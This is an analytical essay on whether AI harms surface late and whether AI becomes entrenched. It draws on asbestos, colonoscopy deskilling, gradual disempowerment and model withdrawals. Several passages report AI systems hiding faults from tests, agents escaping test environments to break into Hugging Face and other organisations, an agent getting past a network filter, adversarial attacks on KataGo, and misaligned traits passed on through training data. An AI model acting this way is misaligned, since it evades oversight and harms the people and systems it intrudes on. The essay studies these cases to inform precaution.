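Companies concealed evidence about asbestos and lead, but an independent scientist could still measure the substance itself, as Clair Patterson did with lead. Unlike asbestos fibres, which behave the same way whether or not anyone is studying them, an AI system might behave well during a test and badly in ordinary use. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* discusses systems that appear to be under control when they are not, and suggests that signs of deception in a small model could mean that larger ones are deceptive but better at hiding it.

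This would limit the value of repeated testing. Suppose 80 of 100 AI systems are safe, 10 have an ordinary fault that each test reveals half the time, and 10 have a fault that never shows in a test, so 20% are faulty at the start. After one round, testers have found about 5 of the ordinary faults, and 15 of the remaining 95 systems, or 16%, are faulty. After ten rounds, they have found nearly all the ordinary faults, but 10 of the remaining 90 systems, or 11%, still have a hidden fault, and further testing would not reduce that figure.

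The wrong test can also miss a chemical hazard every time. No animal experiment would have revealed that CFCs destroy ozone. Once chemists understood the process, they could design a suitable test, because CFCs react the same way whether or not anyone is testing them. An AI system that can recognise when people are testing it might change its behaviour and pass the new test while still being hazardous.

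Kapoor and colleagues expect AI systems to keep behaving in unintended ways that tests often miss. A test can miss a fault because the system hides it or because nobody thought to look for it. In either case, they advise treating every AI system as possibly misaligned (pursuing something other than what its developers intended) and giving none enough power to cause a catastrophe. They also recommend research into how models work internally, which could reveal faults that don't show in a system's behaviour, much as Herbert Needleman found lead in the teeth of children who seemed healthy.

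## How long AI harms have taken to surface

The entrenchment argument starts from the claim that some serious harms from AI become visible only years after the use that causes them begins. One way to test this claim is to measure how long known problems took to surface. Each case needs dates for when exposure began, when someone first detected the harm, and when the harm became public, since whoever detects it may not disclose it right away. The definitions of exposure and harm also differ from case to case.

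### Security incidents in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. Agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Exposure began when the agents could reach outside systems, and the harm was the break-in, which both companies have confirmed.

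According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents got onto the internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, without knowing whose AI was responsible. OpenAI's staff began investigating after an internal alert on 19 July and traced the attack to their own models the next day. OpenAI disclosed this publicly on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's announcement (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

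Digital records made the Hugging Face breach quick to trace. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face passwords and keys among the agents' files, and Hugging Face recognised two that it had already replaced after the attack. Richard Doll had no comparable records at the Rochdale asbestos factory and had to infer the cause of the cancers from death rates.

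The first warnings came before July. Around 26 May a team at OpenAI saw agents using the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June a monitoring alert showed staff that agents in a test were probing the internal network, and the staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They took the service offline and added restrictions. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents reached the internet again the next day.

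OpenAI took about eight weeks to trace the attack if the count starts on 26 May, or twelve days if it starts on 8 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier episodes as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response. It adds that the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood the significance of the agents' communication with one another. This resembles what the European Environment Agency calls institutional ignorance.

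Other incidents of 2026 took months to become known. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached outside organisations during tests going back to April. Breaches during Google's tests date from May and were confirmed in September. In June an AI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The company responsible learned of this in August and reported it to the government in September.

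In all these cases the harm happened at once. The delay came afterwards, because people took time to notice the intrusion, work out its cause and decide when to tell others. Better monitoring and a legal duty to report could shorten such delays. The incidents therefore only weakly support the first premise, which concerns harms that stay invisible for years.

### Whether AI weakens doctors' unaided skill

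Some doctors use AI during colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel with a camera. The software marks possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and the doctor removes them. Doctors who get used to this help may search less carefully without it and miss adenomas. Some of their patients would then develop cancers that the examination could have prevented.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for the first step in this chain. The exposure was a doctor's regular use of AI software. To detect an effect, they measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one adenoma or cancer. Earlier research had linked higher detection rates to fewer later cancers, so the rate works somewhat like a biomarker.

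Four Polish centres introduced the software in November and December 2021 as part of a trial. It then switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the change, to give the doctors time to get used to the software. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

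Before the AI software was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without it, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the true fall could be anywhere from slight to very large. If the estimate is right and AI caused the change, doctors found no adenoma in about 60 more patients in every 1,000.

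The main difficulty is that the patients changed too. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. They carried out 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with and without AI. Patients examined without AI were slightly younger than before, and younger people have fewer adenomas. Adjusting for age and sex hardly altered the result, but people from a waiting list may differ in ways nobody recorded. The doctors may also have hurried when they were busier, and the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

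Before the doctors had the AI software, they found adenomas in 28.4% of patients. After they got it, the rate fell to 25.3% on days with the software and 22.4% on days without it. The software looks helpful when only the two later figures are compared. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that such comparisons, which many randomised trials also made, may exaggerate AI's benefit, because doctors who are used to the software may do worse without it. But different patients or a heavier workload could also have lowered both later figures, and the study cannot separate these explanations.

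There are two other reasons to be cautious about this finding. Detection fell most at the two centres where it had been highest, which would happen to some extent if their earlier figures were high partly by luck. The doctors also found as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as before (0.063 per examination compared with 0.062). Advanced adenomas are too rare for a precise comparison, but the study contains no direct sign that doctors missed the growths most likely to become cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reasonably calls the finding "an early signal".

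A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found a polyp (a growth on the bowel lining) of at least 5 millimetres:

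| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on. After adjustment for differences between patients, they did about as well at the end, with the software off, as they had at the start. Three of the six experienced doctors found polyps less often at the end, and three found them more often.

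The Norwegian study did not strictly replicate the Polish one. The Polish doctors were tested without AI during a period when they still used it on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be real but fade once the software is gone. The Norwegian study also used different software and counted polyps by size, without laboratory confirmation of which were adenomas. Its result does not exclude a moderate loss, since the confidence interval for experienced doctors is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, which is close to the drop in Poland.

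*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) studied a Japanese hospital that had installed AI in half of its examination rooms, so its doctors alternated between working with and without it, as doctors in Poland had. From 2021 to 2023 their detection rate without AI did not decline. However, doctors can improve through practice in three years, and that could have hidden a loss of skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) even reported better later results among trainees who had learned with AI, but it studied only six doctors.

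Together these studies make a large and permanent loss of skill within a few years look unlikely. A smaller loss, or one that lasts only while doctors keep relying on the software, remains possible and could be hard to see in ordinary hospital figures. In a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals, the share in which doctors found adenomas rose from 50.7% to 54.9% where AI was available and fell slightly elsewhere. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports that an accompanying editorial raised the concern that the software might hide trainees' lack of skill until they lost access to it.

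The timing is informative even if the Polish result turns out to be wrong. The decline appeared within about three months of the software's introduction. The study's last examination was in March 2022, and the journal published the paper in August 2025, almost three and a half years later. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* (2025), by Spadaccini, Menini and colleagues, had included an earlier version of the figures, but it also came out about three years after the data ended. Most of the delay therefore came from collecting, analysing and publishing the results, and meanwhile other hospitals were buying similar software.

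### The flaw in KataGo

KataGo, the Go program that amateurs learned to beat, was released in 2019 and soon played far better than any person. In late 2022 and early 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues described how to defeat it. They trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, by having the two play repeatedly and rewarding the second program for wins. It eventually won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although it did not play Go well by ordinary standards.

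The attacking program lured KataGo, a Go-playing AI, into building a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring. KataGo did not recognise the danger until it was too late to save the stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked with the researchers, learned the technique and won 14 of 15 games in February 2023 without help from a computer.

Researchers discovered the flaw about three years after KataGo's release. In that time the program had played millions of games against itself and many more against people, without anyone recognising the weakness. Exposure here means playing against the program, and the flaw did no damage beyond lost games. The researchers proved that the flaw exists, but serious harm from a similar flaw in, say, a medical system is only a possibility.

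How long a hidden flaw takes to appear depends on how often people use the system and in what way. Suppose each request has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering a flaw. The flaw would take an average of 2.7 years to appear in a system that handles 1,000 requests a day, but only about a day in one that handles a million. Wide use can therefore reveal rare accidents sooner, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people learn about AI's risks by using it.

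The weakness in KataGo depended on a particular pattern rather than on chance. Neither good players nor the program had much reason to create that pattern, so the weakness might have gone unnoticed in ordinary games for years more. The researchers found it because they searched for ways to make the program lose. Someone with bad intentions could search a more important system in the same way, and would have no reason to publish the result.

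The flaw was also hard to repair once it had been found. KataGo's developers trained the program on the losing positions, which helped it against the original attack. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues trained new opponents against the improved version and still won about nine games in ten. New opponents also beat the two other defences they tried. So the response lag for this flaw was already more than a year, even though the developers could change the program whenever they liked.

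### Traits that pass between models

In July 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported that a model can acquire a fault that nobody can find by reading its training data. Developers often train one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. The researchers told a teacher model that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything else, then trained a student on the remaining lists of numbers. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and about 60% of the time afterwards.

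The researchers called this *subliminal learning* and repeated the experiment with a more worrying trait. They trained a teacher to write insecure computer code, which is known to make some models give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The teacher then produced lists of numbers, and the researchers removed any numbers with obvious bad associations, such as 666. The student trained on those lists gave harmful answers to ordinary questions about 10% of the time. The original model never did, and students trained on numbers from normal teachers did so less than 1% of the time.

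The student picks up the owl preference along with the lists because of how models learn. Training gradually adjusts a model's parameters, the millions or billions of internal numbers that its behaviour depends on. If the student starts with the same parameters as the teacher had, learning to imitate any of the teacher's output tends to move all its parameters in the direction the teacher's had moved. The researchers proved mathematically that this tendency holds for a single, very small step of training. As this explanation predicts, the effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different original models.

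Here exposure means training on a related model's output, detection means comparing the student with one trained on ordinary data, and harm would mean an unwanted trait reaching a product that people use. The researchers demonstrated the transfer in experiments, but nobody has confirmed a case in which it harmed anyone, so there is no delay to measure. Developers had been training models on other models' output for about ten years before these experiments, so any problems the transfer caused in that time went unrecognised.

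The experiments are relevant to delayed harm because the obvious check, filtering the training data, does not work. The trait is present as soon as training ends, but testers may never find it unless they know to ask about animals, which would reveal it in minutes. If developers use the student to train another model of the same family, the trait could also persist after they withdraw the teacher. It is unknown how often this happens outside experiments, where developers mix data from many sources.

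### What a few years of evidence can show

In the table, "Began" gives the date each exposure started, and the last column states whether anyone has shown serious harm.

| Case | Began | Detected | Made public | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | 8 July 2026 | By 16 July; traced to OpenAI on 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Shown: break-in |
| Anthropic's test breaches | April 2026 | By 30 July 2026 | 30 July 2026 | Shown: break-ins |
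| Google's test breaches | May 2026 | By September 2026 | September 2026 | Shown: break-ins |
| Access to Medicare portal | June 2026 | August 2026 | Reported to the government in September 2026 | Shown: access to the portal |
| Doctors' unaided detection | November–December 2021 | After March 2022 | 2025 | Possible |
| KataGo's flaw | 2019 | 2022 | 2022–23 | Flaw shown, serious harm only possible |
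| Subliminal learning | Unknown | 2025 | July 2025 | Transfer shown in experiments, harm only possible |

Harm that someone has shown outside an experiment came to light within about five months, while the cases with delays of years involve harm that is either uncertain or trivial. None of these cases is a confirmed, serious AI harm that took years to surface, so they do not establish the first premise.

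They also could not have refuted it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the mass use of AI chatbots is less than four years old, and any harm from it that takes ten years to appear could not have appeared yet. Most use is more recent still. If total use to date has doubled every year, only a quarter of it is more than two years old. The incidents of 2026 are also right-truncated, because a break-in that takes two years to discover is not yet in the table.

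A common, easily recognised harm that appeared within a year or two would probably have come to light by now, so if it has not been seen, that is some evidence against it. Harms that take ten years to appear would not be in the record yet, whether or not they were coming. Confidence that they will occur should therefore depend on how plausible the mechanism is, and hardly at all on the last few years of experience.

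Colonoscopy is the best place to look for a slow harm from AI because the mechanism is specific and the outcome is measurable. An adenoma usually takes about ten years or more to become cancer, if it ever does. In 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first AI system for finding adenomas. Even if doctors who relied on such software had missed more adenomas from the first day, most of the resulting cancers would appear after 2030. Okumura's group acknowledges in *Reply to Henry and East* (February 2026) that measuring the effect on cancers and deaths will require larger studies with much longer follow-up.

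The benefits of AI are also slow to surface. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, no randomised trial has yet shown that AI-assisted colonoscopy reduces colorectal cancer or deaths from it, and many of the extra adenomas it finds are tiny. Hospitals are adopting the software because it raises detection rates, before anyone can know how many deaths it prevents or causes. A large European trial now under way should provide evidence on cancers and deaths.

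## How hard AI is to remove from institutions and infrastructure

If the European colonoscopy trial eventually shows that detection software does more harm than good, hospitals could buy a different program in weeks, but they could go back to unaided searches only if their doctors still search the bowel well on their own. The premise that AI gets harder to remove as more people use it could therefore be true of AI in general even if it is false for a single model.

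Suppose a benefits office has to decide 1,000 applications a week. It used to employ 50 caseworkers, who each decided 20 a week. Now it has an AI system and ten caseworkers, and recruiting and training more caseworkers would take 26 weeks.

| What the office does | Weeks of disruption | Decisions per week meanwhile | Backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the old model running until another is ready | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
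| Switches the old model off and spends two weeks testing another | 2 | 200 | 1,600 |
| Gives up AI with 10 caseworkers left | 26 | 200 | 20,800 |
| Gives up AI with 30 caseworkers left | 26 | 600 | 10,400 |

If an office stops using AI, the size of the backlog depends on how many caseworkers it has kept, and hardly at all on which model it used. Switching to another model is much easier, but it helps only if the harm comes from the original model and not from relying on AI in general.

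### How people could lose the power to go back

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a much deeper kind of entrenchment, in which people permanently lose control of the economy, culture and the state. It argues that this could happen without any AI system trying to seize power and without a sudden jump in what AI can do.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that institutions serve people fairly well at present, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need human work and thought to function. They suspect that this need protects people more than votes do, and that we overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

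In the United States, about 60% of national output goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. People can pay for what they want mainly because employers need them. A firm that lets AI make decisions may be faster and cheaper than one whose staff check everything, so competition pushes firms to drop the checks. As AI takes over more work, strikes become less effective and producers have less reason to make what people want.

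This need not make anyone poorer at first. If an economy grows tenfold while labour's share of income falls from 60% to 6%, workers earn as much in total as before, and official statistics would show a boom. Kulveit and colleagues fear a later stage in which AI systems outbid people for land and energy.

Governments need people too, to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army and police. Soldiers can refuse orders, and a ruler who loses their support may fall. A government that taxed AI companies and used AI for administration and policing could manage with much less cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and can listen less to its citizens. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison but overstates it by claiming that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty.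 Norway also earns a lot from oil and is still a democracy, which suggests that strong institutions can survive such income if they are in place first.

Culture has depended on people to pass on beliefs and customs, so a movement that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems that write, recommend and converse could keep harmful ideas in circulation without relying on people to pass them on.

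Each loss could make the others worse. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, which makes it easier to replace more workers. An obvious remedy, taxing AI to pay everyone an income, would make people dependent on a government that no longer needed them.

The process could begin before AI can do anyone's whole job. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to stop investing in skills once they think AI will take over the tasks that use them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, describes how people working with AI could displace people working alone, even though the work they do with AI reflects human values less well. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that institutions will come to treat human deliberation as an expensive delay and remove it.

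*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people may detect small losses of control only after they have given up their authority. On this account, AI would become harder to remove while the people who might want to remove it lost the power to insist on it. Asbestos in a ceiling, by contrast, does not weaken the owner's right to take it out.

### Objections and replies

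*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the argument, accepts that most people could lose influence but doubts that everyone would. If AI does all the work, the income goes to the owners of the machines and companies, who by default are people. Governments could also tax any income AI systems earned for themselves. A few people would then hold enormous power, with capable AI advisers to warn them of danger, so they would be unlikely to lose control gradually unless the AI was misaligned. The notes include a guess that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

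Defenders of the argument reply that legal ownership may not bring control. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has no say in how the government spends the money. Shareholders also rely on the state to enforce their rights, and people who lost their savings could no longer fall back on a wage. Critics object to the royal example because English kings lost much of their power through war and revolution, which were impossible to miss.

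David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, concedes that AI that does what its designers intend might be enough to prevent the problem, but he worries that competition would still push people into choices that leave everyone worse off. The disagreement matters a lot for forecasts of human extinction but less for whether AI can be removed. People who had no capital and whose work nobody needed would struggle to get a harmful system withdrawn, even if a few owners were still firmly in charge.

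The notes also suggest that people can deal with a gradual problem as it emerges, when they will understand it better and have more capable AI to help. Asbestos and lead are evidence against relying on this, since both harms developed slowly and governments wasted most of that time. Controls came partly because campaigners, unions and courts could pressure companies and officials. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, that pressure would be weaker by the time people needed it.

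In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) criticises the scenario for leaving out resistance. Jedlička points out that every feedback in it makes the problem worse, although people have often organised against technologies that threatened them. People also react to what they expect. If enough customers expect a bank to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound. Fear of AI could similarly cause serious conflict, or reverse its adoption, before AI could do what people feared.

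*How to Count AIs* (2026), an article about legal liability for AI agents, answers more simply that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. This assumes that these powers would still give people control, which is the point in dispute. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue while politicians rely on AI to draft the laws and carry them out. Jedlička's objection is better because it identifies a process missing from the scenario, but it does not show that resistance would be early or strong enough.

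### Code, skills and contracts

Software companies report some of the heaviest use of AI. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its Claude models wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Both companies sell AI and reported their own figures. The share also depends on how a company counts code that AI drafts and an engineer changes.

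If Anthropic gave up Claude, engineers who now direct and review the model's work could write code instead, so the company would lose less than 80% of its output. Many of them presumably wrote code themselves less than two years ago. Going back would be harder in 2036 if most of the staff had never worked without AI.

The share of code is also a poor measure of lost control. Kulveit and colleagues would prefer to measure the fraction of major corporate decisions AI makes and the amount of money it spends unsupervised. Evidence about lost skill is mixed. The Polish endoscopists may have become worse at searching unaided within months, but the Norwegian ones showed no lasting decline.

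In public administration, the US government has tried to remove an AI model it relied on, Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic won a $200 million defence contract in July 2025. Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026) reports that Claude quickly became part of military work and was the first AI model approved for classified networks. Seven months after the contract, the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, but by then staff had evidently had time to build their work around it.

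### GPT-4o and its users

OpenAI removed its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Users protested online under the hashtag #Keep4o. According to VentureBeat, they said the model's tone and consistency made it valuable for everyday tasks and personal support. OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, and restored the model for paying subscribers.

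OpenAI (2026) said that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work to another model and liked GPT-4o's warmth. The company gave GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 more adjustable personalities, then retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. Some users were angry again, but this time the company did not reverse its decision. The change took about six months.

OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. This figure probably understates how attached people were, because the company had brought the model back only for paying users, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). If one user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it.

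OpenAI's announcement gave no figure for the cost. The company eased the change for businesses by keeping the model available to software developers, and its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* offers organisations that rely on older models a limited period to adapt. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* records that GPT-5.1, one of the replacements, left ChatGPT on 11 March, less than four weeks after GPT-4o.

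### The 19-day suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version for selected security organisations with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company received an order on 12 June barring all foreign nationals from both models. Under American export law, giving a foreign national access counts as an export even inside the United States, as the law firm Steptoe explains. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

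The government ordered Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 after Amazon researchers bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. The company obeyed the order but objected that such a narrow flaw did not justify recalling a product used by so many people. Its other models stayed available, so customers had an immediate substitute.

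The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The suspension had lasted 19 days, according to *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026). Anthropic apologised for the disruption but did not estimate its cost. The company also inconvenienced users by adding a filter that blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. In July customers protested again when Anthropic planned to move Fable 5 out of ordinary subscriptions, and Android Authority (2026) reports that the company extended their access to 12 July.

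The order is evidence that governments still have power over AI companies. But it is weak evidence about how hard AI is to remove once customers rely on it, because they had had the model for only three days.

### The Pentagon's order to phase out Claude

The US Defense Department had used Claude for longer and in more of its work. Anthropic wanted to keep limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, while the department insisted on being free to use them for any lawful purpose. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out (Ma, 2026, *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic*). In early March the department formally declared the company a supply-chain risk. According to the law firm Taft's summary, *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products*,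 the defence secretary also told military contractors to stop doing business with Anthropic.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would challenge the designation in court, according to Fortune (2026). An IT contractor told a reporter that career staff at the department hated the order because they "had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". Air Force Times reported that some users were delaying the change and others were preparing to return to Claude once the dispute ended. The department turned to rival systems, including OpenAI's. The contractor complained that another rival, xAI's Grok, often gave inconsistent answers to the same query.

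Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that changing models on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on the old one takes much longer. Staff would also have to reconfigure the data they feed into the model and rework how they share information with intelligence agencies, which use Claude widely. Then they would have to check that the replacement behaved as the military expected. *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic's AI tools* cites people familiar with the dispute who expected the switch to be expensive and take three months or more. By 20 March, some users warned that it could take 18 months.

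These were forecasts, some from people who wanted to keep Claude, so they do not establish how long the change took or what it cost. But the tasks they list are specific, and nearly all of them grow with use. A department that had tried Claude in one office would have had few people to retrain and few data connections to rebuild. The case therefore supports the premise that AI gets harder to remove as adoption grows, even when a customer is only replacing one model with another.

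Competition between developers makes giving up any one model less disruptive, because customers can usually find another that does similar work. It also makes AI as a whole harder to remove. After each of these withdrawals, people could switch to another model and keep their procedures arranged around AI. This path dependence ties them to AI in general more than to any one product.

None of the three cases shows what happens when a large institution goes back to working without AI. The Pentagon might have managed it in 2026, since the contractor's complaint implies that many operators had only recently started to use AI. Within a decade, many of the people who remember the older methods will have changed jobs or retired. To stay able to work without AI, an institution would have to pay some staff to practise those methods even though AI could do the work more cheaply.

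### What the 2026 training pauses tested

Developers also stopped some of their own work in 2026. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had put a two-week pause on some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. In September OpenAI announced a broader pause after an agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot.

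These decisions are good evidence that a company can pause development despite fierce commercial competition, which weakens the claim that competition makes stopping impossible. However, pausing for weeks is much easier than pausing for years, and each company could expect to resume.

The pauses are much weaker evidence about dependence, because they mainly affected work on future models. ChatGPT and Claude stayed in service, so hospitals, offices and programmers did not have to work without them. OpenAI's September pause also covered some uses of its most capable models with outside tools. If its researchers had to work without those models, a record of how much they got done would be better evidence about dependence than the pause itself.

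## Acting before the harm is visible

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training in 2026 after incidents that nobody could dispute. A slow harm produces no such incidents, so people who want to limit it have to act on weaker evidence, and they will sometimes restrict something harmless.

### What the twelve lessons recommend

The European Environment Agency drew twelve lessons from the cases in its 2001 volume. In most of them, the agency advises officials to use more kinds of knowledge. Officials should look for blind spots in whichever discipline dominates an assessment, listen to workers and local residents, check how people use a product in practice, and examine its claimed benefits as closely as its risks. For delayed harm, the most useful lessons are about persistence, monitoring, alternatives and how much proof to require.

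Scientists can measure how long a substance lasts even when nobody knows whether it is harmful. The agency suggests screening out substances that persist and build up in living tissue, so that any unexpected harm is smaller. Sweden's chemicals policy uses these two properties as stand-ins for undiscovered effects. A screen for persistence alone would have blocked CFCs, even though they were much safer in the kitchen than rival refrigerants. People often want a material because it is durable, so such a screen excludes useful products along with harmful ones.

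Monitoring works best if it starts before a product is in use, because researchers then have a baseline for comparison. British officials could have tracked asbestos workers' health with early twentieth-century techniques, but they never did so systematically. The agency's editors suspect that people expected evidence of any harm to emerge by itself, in time for them to act.

More research doesn't always make a decision easier. In Canada, a mathematical model of interacting fish species became less predictable as researchers added more biological data. The agency therefore advises officials who call for research to specify what question it should answer, how long it will take, who will fund it, and whether to reduce the hazard before or after the results arrive. Britain's Swann Committee, which examined the use of antibiotics in livestock, wrote in 1969 that "the cry for more research should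 not be allowed to hold up our recommendations". Its advice lost influence over the following decades, and researchers did not follow up its concerns about resistant bacteria until the 1990s.

Using several technologies for the same purpose, as the agency also advises, makes it less likely that a hidden harm will be widespread. Suppose one insulation material supplies the whole market and has a 10% chance of a hidden harm. If five materials share the market equally and each has the same chance, the average amount of harm is unchanged. The chance that at least one is harmful rises to 41%, but the chance that all five are harmful is only 1 in 100,000. If any were harmful, it would usually be just one, affecting a fifth of the buildings, and builders would already know how to use the other four. This protection depends on the materials being truly different. Some early substitutes for asbestos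 were also fine fibres, and they carried similar, though much lower, risks.

### How much proof to require

The agency describes several levels of proof, from "scientific suspicion of risk" through "reasonable grounds for concern" and the "balance of evidence" to "beyond all reasonable doubt", the standard in criminal courts. Under Sweden's 1973 chemicals law, regulators needed only scientific suspicion to restrict a substance, while manufacturers had to prove its safety beyond reasonable doubt.

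The European Environment Agency concludes that choosing how much proof to require before acting is a political decision, because it affects who bears the losses from a wrong decision. The right level of proof depends on the possible harm, the benefits, the alternatives, and the consequences of acting unnecessarily or failing to act when needed.

The harder a product is to remove later, the lower the probability of harm that justifies restricting it early. Suppose early restriction costs 10, while discovering the harm late costs 200, mostly because the product is hard to remove by then. If the probability of harm is p, leaving the product alone costs 200 × p on average, so restriction is cheaper when p exceeds 10 ÷ 200, or 5%. If the product stays easy to remove and late discovery costs only 20, the threshold is 10 ÷ 20, or 50%.

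Officials should therefore wait for roughly the balance of evidence before restricting a product that is easy to remove, but something closer to scientific suspicion is enough for one that will become entrenched. The calculation assumes that early restriction prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only half, the thresholds double to 10% for the entrenched product and 100% for the easily removed one, which is then never worth restricting early.

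Officials often can't estimate p reliably, but a rough range may be enough. If experts' estimates run from 10% to 40%, restricting the product that will become entrenched is worthwhile at every estimate, while restricting the removable one is not worthwhile at any of them.

According to the US National Academies, Talbot Page concluded in 1978 that balancing the consequences of both kinds of error is better than trying to avoid only one. The National Academies also caution that people doing such an analysis can too easily assume that removing a hazard takes few resources and creates no significant new risks.

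Governments have not applied a consistent standard for precaution. Garnett and Parsons (2017), in *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle*, examined 15 European Union laws and court decisions and found no clear rule for how much uncertainty or how serious a hazard justified precaution. Courts were more consistent than legislators and generally asked for plausible evidence of a hazard.

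### The value of keeping options open

A restriction on a product can often be lifted later, but it may not be possible to allow the product first and restrict it later. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied this difference using land that could be built on but not restored afterwards. They showed that leaving the land alone has extra value if people may learn more about what it is worth.

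The same reasoning applies to a city considering a new lining for its water pipes. The lining would save £10 million in the first ten years. After that, it would save another £40 million if it is safe, but cause a net loss of £60 million if it is harmful. There is a 30% chance that it is harmful, and laboratory tests will show in ten years whether it is.

| Choice | Result if safe | Result if harmful | Average |
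|---|---|---|---|
| Never use the lining | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| Use it now, with no way to remove it | £50 million | −£50 million | £20 million |
| Wait for the tests, then decide | £40 million | £0 | £28 million |
| Use it now, with removal possible for £5 million | £50 million | £5 million | £36.5 million |

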